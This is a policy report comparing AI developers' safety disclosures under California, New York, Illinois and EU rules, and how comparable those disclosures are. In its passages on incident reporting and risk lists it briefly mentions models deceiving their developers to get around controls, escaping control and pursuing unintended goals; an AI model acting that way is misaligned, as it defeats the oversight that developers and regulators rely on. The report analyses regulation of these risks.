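# Comparable public disclosure of AI developers' safety practices, and who defines the activities covered

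## What do AI developers disclose about safety, and what would make it comparable?

AI developers' safety disclosures describe how they test their most capable models and what they do to limit the severe harms those models could cause, such as giving help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack on their own, or escaping their developer's control. Developers publish this information or file it with a government. A few companies began disclosing it voluntarily. California and the European Union now require it by law, and New York and Illinois will from 1 January 2027.

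Few companies fall under these rules. The three state laws apply to frontier developers, companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, those whose yearly revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Even if two such companies publish everything the law requires, a reader may be unable to tell from their reports which one runs the greater risk or takes the greater care.

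### The four kinds of document

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) set the pattern for the other states. It calls for four kinds of document (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

The frontier AI framework describes how a company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must have one. It must cover ten topics, including how the company sets its capability thresholds (the levels of model ability at which it will add safeguards or stop), how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from its own internal use of its models. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Each company must also follow its own framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out in its comparison of the laws that this makes the framework's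 commitments legally binding.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include seven basic items, none of which concerns danger: a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and whatever else it did to follow its framework. It may put all this in a system card or model card, which developers were already issuing with their models, so the law lets each company keep its existing format.

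The internal-use summary covers models used inside the company, which may be more capable than any model on sale. A large frontier developer sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer choose the other schedule and tell the state in writing, while New York requires the regulator to agree to it.

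Incident reporting applies to every frontier developer, large or not. Three of the four reportable events involve actual harm: death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), death or injury after a loss of control, and harm from any catastrophic risk that materialises. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. On the reporting form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident arose from internal use.

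The public sees the framework and the transparency report, with any redactions the company can justify. The internal-use summaries and incident reports go to the regulator in confidence, and the state laws exempt them from public-records requests. California will publish a yearly digest of incidents from 2027, but it will be anonymised and aggregated, so it cannot be used to compare companies.

The EU's Code of Practice is a detailed guide that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories give their full framework and a full report on each model to the European AI Office, which regulates the largest models. They publish a summary of either document only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A developer may therefore publish a document in California and give a fuller version only to European officials.

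### The four regimes

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | More than 10^25 operations; the AI Office may exempt models above the line or add models below it |
| Revenue threshold | Over $500 million a year for most duties | Same | Same | None |
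| Risks | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident involving weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, or escape from control | Same | Same | Significant impact through weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence or harmful manipulation |
| Public documents | Framework; transparency report | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same, with machine-readable risk summaries; audit summary and redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model report, where necessary |
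| Documents for the regulator | Internal-use summary; incident reports | Same; disclosure statement every two years | Same; disclosure statement every year | Framework; model report; incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
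| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101 of the Act |
| Dates | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

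The state columns are nearly the same. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's client alert, calls the thresholds in the three statutes materially identical. In California and New York, the civil penalties for breaking these disclosure duties apply only to large frontier developers, even though smaller ones must also provide the basic transparency report and the incident reports.

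Descriptions of New York's law from 2025 often concern a version that has since been replaced. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that had cost more than $100 million in computing to train. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), California's definition of a covered model replaced that test. The amendments, which the governor signed in March 2026, also replaced most of the rest of the text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now retains New York's own approach mostly in its details. A company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each framework topic, whereas California's law requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. The 72-hour clock for incidents starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred.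 A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services may also write rules, including further reporting requirements, a general power that SB 53 gives to no Californian agency.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly outside audit of compliance. It also requires large developers to supply their risk summaries in machine-readable form. This should make the summaries easier to collect, but developers could still answer different questions in the same format.

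The European regime is the broadest. Its threshold is ten times lower than the American thresholds, and its list of risks includes harmful manipulation, which the American lists omit. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

### From pledges to law

Companies were publishing safety frameworks before any state required them to. In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises to assess and reduce severe risks and to publish a framework for doing so. That year, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have gone much further by requiring developers to be able to shut their models down entirely and placing duties on providers of computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked a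 group of academics for advice.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) became the intellectual basis of the state laws. It found that the industry had not settled on norms of transparency and remained opaque in key areas. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state would rely on companies' expertise, since they know most about their own models, but check their claims through published information, outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and incident reports. It also recommended that policymakers develop clear standards for the published information.

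SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, largely omits that last element. It requires publication but sets few standards for what a framework or risk summary must contain. The drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that the requirements became looser over time. One version required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and required independent audits from 2030, but the final law includes neither provision.

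Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and other states took it up. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Pressure from the technology industry had pulled its text back towards California's, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the Illinois law's audit as a significant step beyond the other two laws. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the more demanding bills failed, while the modest ones, which mirrored what the industry already did, became law.

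This history helps explain why the statutes make reporting mandatory but standardise only the headings that every company must address. Yet California's legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently, and declared that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was required. New York's made nearly the same finding. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a multi-author Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, still lists how detailed a framework should be among the choices that California has to make.

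### What comparability means

Accountants have worried about this problem for much longer and have the most exact vocabulary for it. The *Conceptual Framework* of the IFRS Foundation, whose standards govern company accounts in many countries, defines comparability as the quality that lets users "identify and understand similarities in, and differences among, items". Because comparability is a relation between at least two items, no single report can have it, however thorough, and no company can achieve it alone.

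Consistency, as distinct from comparability, means using the same methods for the same items, either from one period to the next within a company or across companies in a single period. A developer that runs the same tests on every model it releases is consistent over time, so readers can follow its progress. But if a rival always runs a different set of tests, readers can't rank the two. The Foundation treats comparability as the goal and consistency as a help in reaching it.

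Comparability also differs from uniformity. In the Foundation's words, "like things must look alike and different things must look different". If a regulator made every developer rate its biological risk as low, medium or high, the reports would look the same even if one company had tested with specialists over several weeks and another with a multiple-choice quiz. *Comparability of disclosures* (2015), a staff paper for the Foundation's standard-setting board, the IASB, gives an example from airlines. Two airlines may each list "aircraft" among their assets, but if one flies freight over long distances and the other carries passengers on short hops, their planes wear out at different rates and the shared label hides that difference.

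The same paper records a disagreement that matters for AI. Some critics of the accounting standards think flexibility itself is the problem, because companies that may choose their own presentation will choose differently. Others think differences in presentation are harmless as long as each company explains what it did, and that problems start when a reader cannot tell whether two similar labels cover the same thing. The staff had seen this among media companies, where "programming assets" sometimes included inventories and sometimes did not, and the notes to the accounts did not always make clear which.

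Both positions have some merit. An explanation can help readers see that two figures differ in kind, but if nobody ran the same test, readers still lack the figures they need for a comparison.

### What two reports must share

Two developers might each report that its new model stayed below its own threshold for dangerous help with biological weapons. A reader can conclude that the models are about equally safe in this respect only if the two reports match on five points, or at least let the reader adjust for the differences.

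To be comparable in scope, the reports must cover the same kind of model at the same stage. If one company tested its model with the safeguards switched off and the other tested the version that customers receive, the results describe different systems. The state laws set the computing threshold for a covered model but do not define terms such as "extensively" and "substantially modified."

A report that a model is "below the threshold" means little unless the reader knows where the company set the threshold. The statutes define catastrophic risk in detail, including the number of casualties, but they leave each company to define the level of capability that could lead to it.

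One company may measure how many expert questions a model answers correctly, while another measures how much faster a novice completes a laboratory task. Even on the same test, scores will differ if one model gets one attempt at each question and the other gets ten. None of the three state laws specifies a measure.

Disclosures are harder to compare when they cover different periods. A transparency report describes a model at its release. Developers may have run different versions of a test on two models released nine months apart, and either model may have changed since. Internal-use summaries are also harder to compare when one company files quarterly and another has arranged a different schedule.

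Readers cannot compare one developer's bare statement that risk is acceptable with another's page of results for each test, because the level of detail differs too much. California requires "summaries" of assessments but sets no minimum for what a summary contains.

Some of these conditions are harder to meet than others. A reader can often correct for a difference in period, and a company can fix a lack of detail by publishing more. Differences in definition and measure are harder to resolve because they come from decisions each company made before it had anything to report.

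### Who needs to compare, and for what

Regulators have the most obvious use for comparable disclosures. They may be able to tell from a single report whether a company followed its own framework, but they need to compare several to learn what ordinary practice is and who falls short of it. California's Department of Technology must also advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer still fit. Ziosi describes producing evidence for later policy as a main purpose of SB 53, and evidence from five companies is much less useful if it cannot be combined.

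A customer choosing between two models, such as a hospital or bank, needs a comparison of the versions currently on sale, in terms a purchasing department can follow. Investors care about that too, but they also need to follow one company over time to see whether its exposure to fines or a disaster is growing. The accounting staff heard that people who benchmark many companies at once are constrained by the cost of processing the reports, and often buy figures that a data firm has already adjusted to a common basis.

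Researchers ask for the most disclosure, because to study whether a safeguard works they need the methods as well as the results, in enough detail to repeat a test or pool findings from several developers. Rival developers also read the reports. A large frontier developer must describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" in its framework, which is hard without knowing what the rest of the industry does. Bommasani and colleagues expected greater transparency to advance competition, and a company whose safeguards do better on a common measure can advertise that. But a company might equally learn from the same measure how little its competitors do without consequences.

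These readers want different things, and the accounting staff doubted that one set of documents could always satisfy them all. If a developer replaces its own test with the one its rivals use, the customer can compare developers more easily, but the investor can no longer compare the developer's new results with its earlier ones. The developer can avoid this problem by running both tests on at least one model and publishing the two results together.

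## Should a disclosure rule state principles or list what to report?

How closely two developers' reports match depends partly on how much of their content the law fixes in advance. A principles-based rule states an aim or a subject and leaves the rest to the company. A prescriptive rule fixes the items, definitions, measures or format. Lawmakers seldom choose either extreme, and one statute can be more prescriptive about some duties than others. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, a study of how to regulate frontier AI, therefore advise against calling a whole regime specific or vague, and instead place each requirement on a range between the two.

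### From an open description to a set measure

A state might want to know how developers test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. The loosest rule would require each company to describe its approach to severe risks. A company could comply by writing two pages about its research culture without mentioning biology.

If a law lists biology as a topic, companies have to cover it, though one sentence may be enough. A law can go further and require them to report which tests they ran, who ran them, whether the safeguards were on at the time, what the results were and where the tests fall short. Two companies would then answer the same questions, each in its own words and about its own tests.

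A template divides the answer into fields and defines each one. One field might hold the number of attempts the model had at each question, and another the hours specialists spent on the test. A reader could then compare companies' entries field by field. The strictest rule also fixes the measure and the method, so every company asks its model the same questions, allows the same number of attempts and reports the score.

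The more specific a disclosure rule is, the fewer decisions it leaves to the company. But even a template can require a company to record how it ran a test without telling it which test to run. A law can therefore be strict about reporting while the science of testing is still unsettled.

### Where the current rules fall

SB 53 mostly names topics, listing ten that a framework must cover. Its transparency report mixes two designs. The basic items, such as the release date, are specified exactly, like fields in a template, but developers need only provide "summaries" of their risk assessments, which matter more to safety. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains these duties, encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in the report but expressly doesn't require it.

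The RAISE Act goes a little further. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the Senate text of the amendments, requires developers to cover the same topics "in detail" but does not define how much detail is enough. The Act is much more precise about ownership. Each large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement in the form that the state prescribes, and a privately held one must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The Act has no equally precise rules for what developers report about danger, although the new state office could add them through its rulemaking power.

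The EU Code sets detailed requirements for its model report. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four named risks, estimate how likely and severe each is, and decide whether the level is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and repeat the process until it is. They then report the process and the safeguards to the AI Office. Providers have some choice of method, but under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) they accept that they will often need at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

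The EU's Model Documentation Form is a true template, with defined fields. It belongs to a different part of the Code, which covers what a model is and how its provider built it rather than how dangerous it might be. Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, present the form as a user-friendly way to compile the required information. The software vendor Dastra's copy, *Model Documentation Form*, shows that providers must give a unique identifier as the model's name and list the publicly available versions that the documentation covers. The same entry in a safety report would tell readers which version of a model the results describe, which is often unclear.

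The *Model Documentation Form*, however, is not intended for the public. According to the form, companies that build products on a model receive their items without asking. The AI Office and national authorities receive theirs only on request, and must state a legal basis and a purpose.

A template can still leave most of the content open. The EU also has a template for public summaries of training data, and the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* records that it should let providers give the summary "in narrative form". Two companies can therefore fill in the same section with accounts that have little in common.

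None of these regimes requires a set measure of catastrophic risk. The state laws define one quantity, the computing power used to train a model, which includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning. But they use it only to determine which companies they cover, and those companies need not include it in their transparency reports.

### One duty in three wordings

The security of model weights is a practical example of these differences. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's protections, at a small fraction of the cost of training it. All three regimes address this danger.

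| | The duty | What a company could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | The framework "describes how" the developer "approaches" cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, by insiders or outsiders | Almost every specific: the attackers it expects, the protections it uses, how many people can reach the weights, whether anyone has tested the defences |
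| New York: RAISE Act | The framework "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" the same practices | Any specific that it can argue is not a necessary detail; any judgement of whether the protection is good enough |
| EU: Code of Practice | The signatory keeps the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft "acceptable", and reports its measures to the AI Office | Much of the detail in any public summary; the whole duty, for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download |

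A company might write, "We protect unreleased model weights with strict access controls and continuous monitoring." That sentence arguably describes an approach, as California requires, but it could appear in any developer's framework. New York would require the company to say more, but the company could still choose which details to give. It might explain its encryption at length without saying how many employees can copy the weights.

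The Code requires a conclusion as well as a description. A signatory must state which kinds of attacker it intends to keep out, and must protect the weights until it securely deletes them or releases them for download. An official can then ask whether the measures are adequate for the threat. But each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies can reach the same conclusion by different standards.

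According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the June 2025 version of New York's bill called for "reasonable cybersecurity protections" that would appropriately reduce the risk if the company implemented them. A company with poor security could not have complied just by describing it accurately. The final Act requires a more detailed description but drops that test of quality, which shows that a disclosure rule can require more detail without setting a higher standard of safety.

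A list-based version of this duty might require a company to report whether it encrypts stored weights, how many people can copy them, and when an outside team last tested whether it could steal them. Publishing some of this information would help thieves, which is a reason to give those answers only to a regulator or to report them in broad ranges.

### The case for leaving room

The best argument for principles is that testing what a model can do is not a settled science. Testers have to draw out a model's abilities with the right prompts, tools and extra training, a process that researchers call elicitation. Schuett and colleagues describe the testing of dangerous capabilities as more art than science, and point out that the best way to draw out an ability can differ from one model to another. The developer's own staff usually know best how to do it. Requiring every company to use the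 same procedure could also make comparisons misleading, because it might reveal nearly everything that one model can do and only half of what another can. The scores would look comparable but could rank the models in the wrong order.

Detailed rules also become outdated, because legislatures are slow to amend statutes and standards bodies that work by consensus can be slow too. A principle can be useful before anyone knows the right method, because the company has to find one and defend it. If a company invents a better test, a principle lets it switch at once, whereas a fixed list could require it to keep running the old one.

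Companies can also comply with a list while defeating its purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected official emissions tests and ran cleanly only during them. They also cite American nuclear power, where regulators began with specific requirements for reactors that did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island and came to seem too burdensome. From the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards broader principles. Nuclear regulators started out with more expertise than the industry because the military had developed the technology, an advantage AI regulators lack.

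### The case for a list

Principles leave companies unsure what will satisfy the law. Gluck noted that New York's original bill was less detailed than California's, which gave developers more discretion but also more uncertainty. A company that has to describe its approach may learn only in court that its description was too thin, whereas a company given a list knows its report is complete once it has filled in every field.

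A rule that lists what to report is also easier to enforce. An official can see at once that a field is empty, but needs expertise and time to show that a narrative is inadequate. Specific answers also strengthen SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An investigator would struggle to prove that a company's protections are not "robust", but can check a statement that it encrypts all its stored weights.

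Lists also make boilerplate harder to write. Lawyers have good reason to prefer statements that will still be true next year whatever the company does, and securities regulators have long struggled with the resulting boilerplate. A company can use such statements to describe its approach, but it has to give a specific number if the rule requires it to report how many people have access to the model weights.

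A list of required items probably helps most with comparison. Companies that choose what to report will tend to include the results that flatter them, even if each report is honest. A list requires all of them to answer the awkward questions too, and a blank is informative because readers know an answer was required.

The case for principles and the case for a list conflict less than they appear to. The arguments from immature science mainly concern which tests a company should run and which safeguards it should adopt, and they give little reason to let it omit how many attempts its model had or whether the safeguards were on. The Volkswagen case shows the risk of trusting a single fixed measure, but a template that required companies to describe their test conditions would help readers spot such problems.

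### What precision costs

Legal scholars commonly analyse this choice as one between rules and standards. Louis Kaplow's 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards* distinguishes the two by when the law's content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit, while a court or regulator decides much of what a standard requires afterwards, as with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to use because everyone they affect has to work out what they mean. Kaplow concluded that rules become more attractive the more often people will apply them.

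If a precise rule costs an extra F to draft and saves s each time someone uses it, it breaks even after F/s uses. For example, if the extra drafting costs $2 million and each use saves $10,000, the rule breaks even after 200 uses.

A precise disclosure rule can be worthwhile for frontier AI even though few companies have to comply, because it saves effort for readers as well as for companies. Suppose ten developers each publish four transparency reports a year, and 25 regulators, customers and researchers each read all 40. That makes 1,000 readings a year, and at the same saving for each reading, the precise rule would make up for the extra effort it requires within three months. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why the saving depends on the number of readings and not just the number of companies.

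The choice between principles and a list depends on how often people will use a rule before it goes out of date. A requirement to report the model's version could last for decades. A requirement to report scores on a particular biology quiz becomes outdated once every new model scores near the top, and lawmakers must then draft a new one. Kaplow's reasoning therefore supports precise rules for reporting lasting facts about a model and its tests, and looser rules for choosing the tests.

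SB 53 complicates the theory because much of its content comes from each company's own framework rather than from the legislature or a court. This spares the legislature most of the drafting work but leaves readers to learn a different set of definitions for each developer.

### Beginning with principles

Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers begin with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce the risks from frontier AI to an acceptable level, and make the rules more specific as good practice emerges. They also recommend that regulators and independent experts closely oversee how companies comply, and that governments quickly build the expertise to do this.

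But they don't apply this advice evenly. They examined nine safety practices and concluded that requirements for testing models and setting capability thresholds should stay abstract for now. They put the security of model weights near the middle of the range between abstract and specific, because the controls are complex but national security experts already know a good deal about them. Requirements to report information "should likely be quite specific", because governments already know roughly which categories of information they need, model cards are widely used, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold information. The study therefore gives little support to the argument that disclosure rules should be loose because the science is immature.

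The recommendations rest on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if any of them fails. By late 2026, some of the assumptions had held up better than others.

The first assumption is that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly. Lawmakers have since mostly agreed on which risks to list. California and New York use the same list, and the EU's overlaps heavily with it. That is enough agreement to set the topics a report should cover. But lawmakers have not agreed on how to measure the risks, so the assumption is still a reason not to require a single test.

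The second argument, that many safety practices are still new, has weakened more for documents than for safeguards. New York's legislature found that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a sample based mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53, with example wording and placeholders for a company to complete. A regulator could probably draft a similar form, since a nonprofit has done so. But METR does not believe the sample is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels.

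Developers are plausibly best placed to invent safety practices, since they have the models and many of the leading researchers, but their incentives differ from the public's. Schuett and colleagues were unsure whether this favours principles or rules for safety practices in general, though they thought it favoured specificity in reporting.

The assumption that regulators lack expertise still largely holds, though governments have begun to address it. New York will charge large frontier developers for the cost of administering its Act, so the new office will have funding that doesn't depend on yearly budget negotiations. In remarks collected in *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who drafted the EU Code urged the AI Office to keep adding guidance as the technology develops.

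A further assumption is that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. That may well be true, but it helps only if someone judges those practices. California's SB 53 imposes no general duty on companies to keep risk acceptable, and no state official has to judge a framework adequate before a company relies on it. California has adopted the flexibility that Schuett and colleagues recommended without the close oversight they wanted alongside it. The EU's system is closer to their proposal because the AI Office receives full reports and companies must keep risk acceptable.

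Finally, they assumed that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty. A company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford good lawyers. That assumption is weaker in Europe, where there is no revenue threshold. The Code's chairs wrote its safety chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that a computing threshold that covered only a handful of models when the AI Act passed might soon be out of date. A clear list would be more useful to smaller newcomers.

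Together, the assumptions still favour flexibility about how to test and protect a model, but they give much weaker support to flexibility about what to report.

### What developers have asked for

The *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, from a group of model providers, makes the fullest industry argument against detailed disclosure. The providers called many requirements in the EU Code's second draft "overly prescriptive" and warned that they could restrict the development of best practices. They wanted to report a model's size in predefined bands instead of an exact number of parameters. They also proposed bands for computing and energy use, because no standard method of measurement existed. They offered "a general statement explaining any testing carried out on the model" instead of a description of all tests and results.

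These requests would have very different effects. Bands are less precise, but readers can still compare two companies that use the same ones, so this request would keep the template and make it less exact. A general statement about testing would remove most of what readers need to make a comparison. The providers' reason was that results could contain trade secrets and other sensitive information. That is a better argument for limiting who sees the results than for leaving them out of a regulator's copy, and the Model Documentation Form already limits what different readers see.

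The providers wanted the draft's detailed measures for securing model weights removed, preferring outcome-based goals, and objected to a requirement to keep weights on dedicated devices. They also opposed repeating evaluations every six months, which they said would divert safety staff from more useful work, and suggested testing again after material changes instead. The concern about staff time is reasonable, but their proposal makes the timing of each report depend on what a company considers material.

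In the same paper, the providers complained that the draft had not defined a "reasonable period of time" for answering the AI Office and that terms such as "algorithmic insights" were unclear. They wanted general wording for what they must disclose and exact wording for when and to what their duties apply. This makes sense for a company, because general disclosure requirements give it choices, while vague deadlines expose it to penalties. But vague requirements and vague deadlines are both a problem for readers who want to compare companies.

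The drafters made some concessions to providers. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the key performance indicators, specific markers of compliance that providers had objected to. But the chairs made the reporting commitments more precise instead and added the documentation form. The final Code also leaves large-scale discrimination off its list of compulsory risks, as providers had asked, and keeps a commitment on weight security. Some in industry still found the Code too specific. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* cautions that the Code's guidelines for compliance and audit structures may conflict with companies' existing processes.

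More recently the debate has turned towards outside checks. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five large developers and finds Anthropic's approach to transparency the most extensive. Anthropic also proposes a 15-day deadline for reporting stolen model weights and has the most detailed plan for keeping assessors independent, including assigning them at random. OpenAI wants every state law to require a public safety framework, incident reporting and independent audits. Microsoft's 2023 proposals include annual transparency reports. Meta's statement has little on transparency reporting and does not mention external audits.

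Google favours annual audits by established firms, which would initially focus on whether a company had followed its own stated process. Such audits would make each report more trustworthy, but reports from different companies still wouldn't be comparable, because each company would be audited against its own process. Pielemeier and colleagues judge that the five companies' proposals, despite their urgency, still lack clear rules, and call for governance that clearly assigns responsibility and liability.

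## How comparable are the disclosures companies publish now?

Because the rules let companies decide so much of what they disclose, outsiders have had to make the comparisons. Since 2023, nonprofits and university researchers have written checklists and scored developers' documents against them. The scores give a fair picture of which subjects each developer covers and in how much detail, but readers can't yet use them to judge whose models are more dangerous or who controls the danger better.

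### Twelve frameworks, one checklist

The most detailed comparison of frontier AI frameworks comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria. They took the criteria from earlier work by Campos and colleagues that adapted risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they expected a young industry to fall well short of that benchmark.

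The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% for partial coverage, and 100% for exemplary coverage. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will". The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

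Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. This can exceed every real company's score because different companies may do best on different criteria. The ceiling was 51%, nearly three times the median score, so companies could improve a great deal by copying commitments that their competitors had already published.

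Companies have more room to improve in governance, where the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%, than in risk analysis, where the ceiling was 28% and the median 17%. Risk analysis includes setting thresholds and deciding how much risk to accept. Companies can copy banks' use of board committees and auditors, but nobody has published a good method for measuring catastrophic risk from AI. A regulator could therefore standardise what companies report about governance well before it could standardise their risk measurements.

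Some subjects were missing from almost every company's disclosures. No company scored above 10% on having a process to find kinds of risk it had not already listed, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

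Small differences between these scores mean little, because the study reports some of them inconsistently. Its tables give OpenAI 35% for governance and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, 38%, while its discussion gives them 39% and 42%. Those four-point discrepancies are larger than Meta's one-point overall lead over Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

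METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of nine elements appear in the same twelve companies' frameworks, without grading them. All twelve contain accountability measures, eleven cover the security of model weights, and nine say something about when or how often the company will test its models. Yet Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve a score of 10% or less on how often they test. Both findings can be true because a framework can address the timing of tests without committing to an interval. A law that specifies only the headings will tend to produce documents that contain most of METR's elements but score badly on SaferAI's assessment.

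Companies also differed on which dangers to include in their frameworks. In METR's December 2025 comparison, Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. OpenAI's added AI self-improvement, and Google DeepMind's also included harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend.

### Pledges, transparency and overall conduct

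In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on the evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

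The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their main model and business, from training data to energy use. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

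That drop is hard to interpret because the researchers kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones, often with stricter requirements. Companies could once earn a point for describing several of a model's capabilities in general terms, but now they have to list the ones they specifically trained it for. The rise from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 is also hard to interpret. The indicators stayed the same, but companies began submitting their own reports, whereas the researchers had previously searched for the information themselves. Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but left both out in 2025.

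The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest comparison, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. The areas include frameworks and risk assessment, but also governance, harms that have already happened, and plans for much more powerful AI. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averages the grades.

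Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition, which covered eight companies. Since then, OpenAI has dropped from a C+ and Meta has risen from a D, while xAI and DeepSeek both fell from a D to an F. These changes are easier to interpret than those in the Transparency Index because the institute kept 35 of its indicators and most of its panel.

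### When a document is silent

Every scorer has to decide how to score a practice that a company hasn't mentioned. A framework that doesn't mention internal audit might come from a company that has no auditors, or from one whose lawyers saw no reason to include them.

The simplest way to score a company that discloses nothing about a practice is to count the practice as absent. Wang and colleagues gave a company 0 on an indicator whenever they found no adequate public evidence, while acknowledging that it might be keeping its pledge privately. On the security of model weights, the average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored 0. But companies have good reasons to be discreet about security, and some of these companies mostly don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect. A 0 could therefore mean that a company was careless, that it was secretive, or that the question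 hardly applied to it.

A company can also score zero on an indicator because the scorer missed information it had disclosed. For the six companies that did not submit reports to the Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues searched for information themselves and also had an AI agent search. On average, the agent found information that the researchers had missed for 13 indicators per company, and it missed information that they had found for 8.

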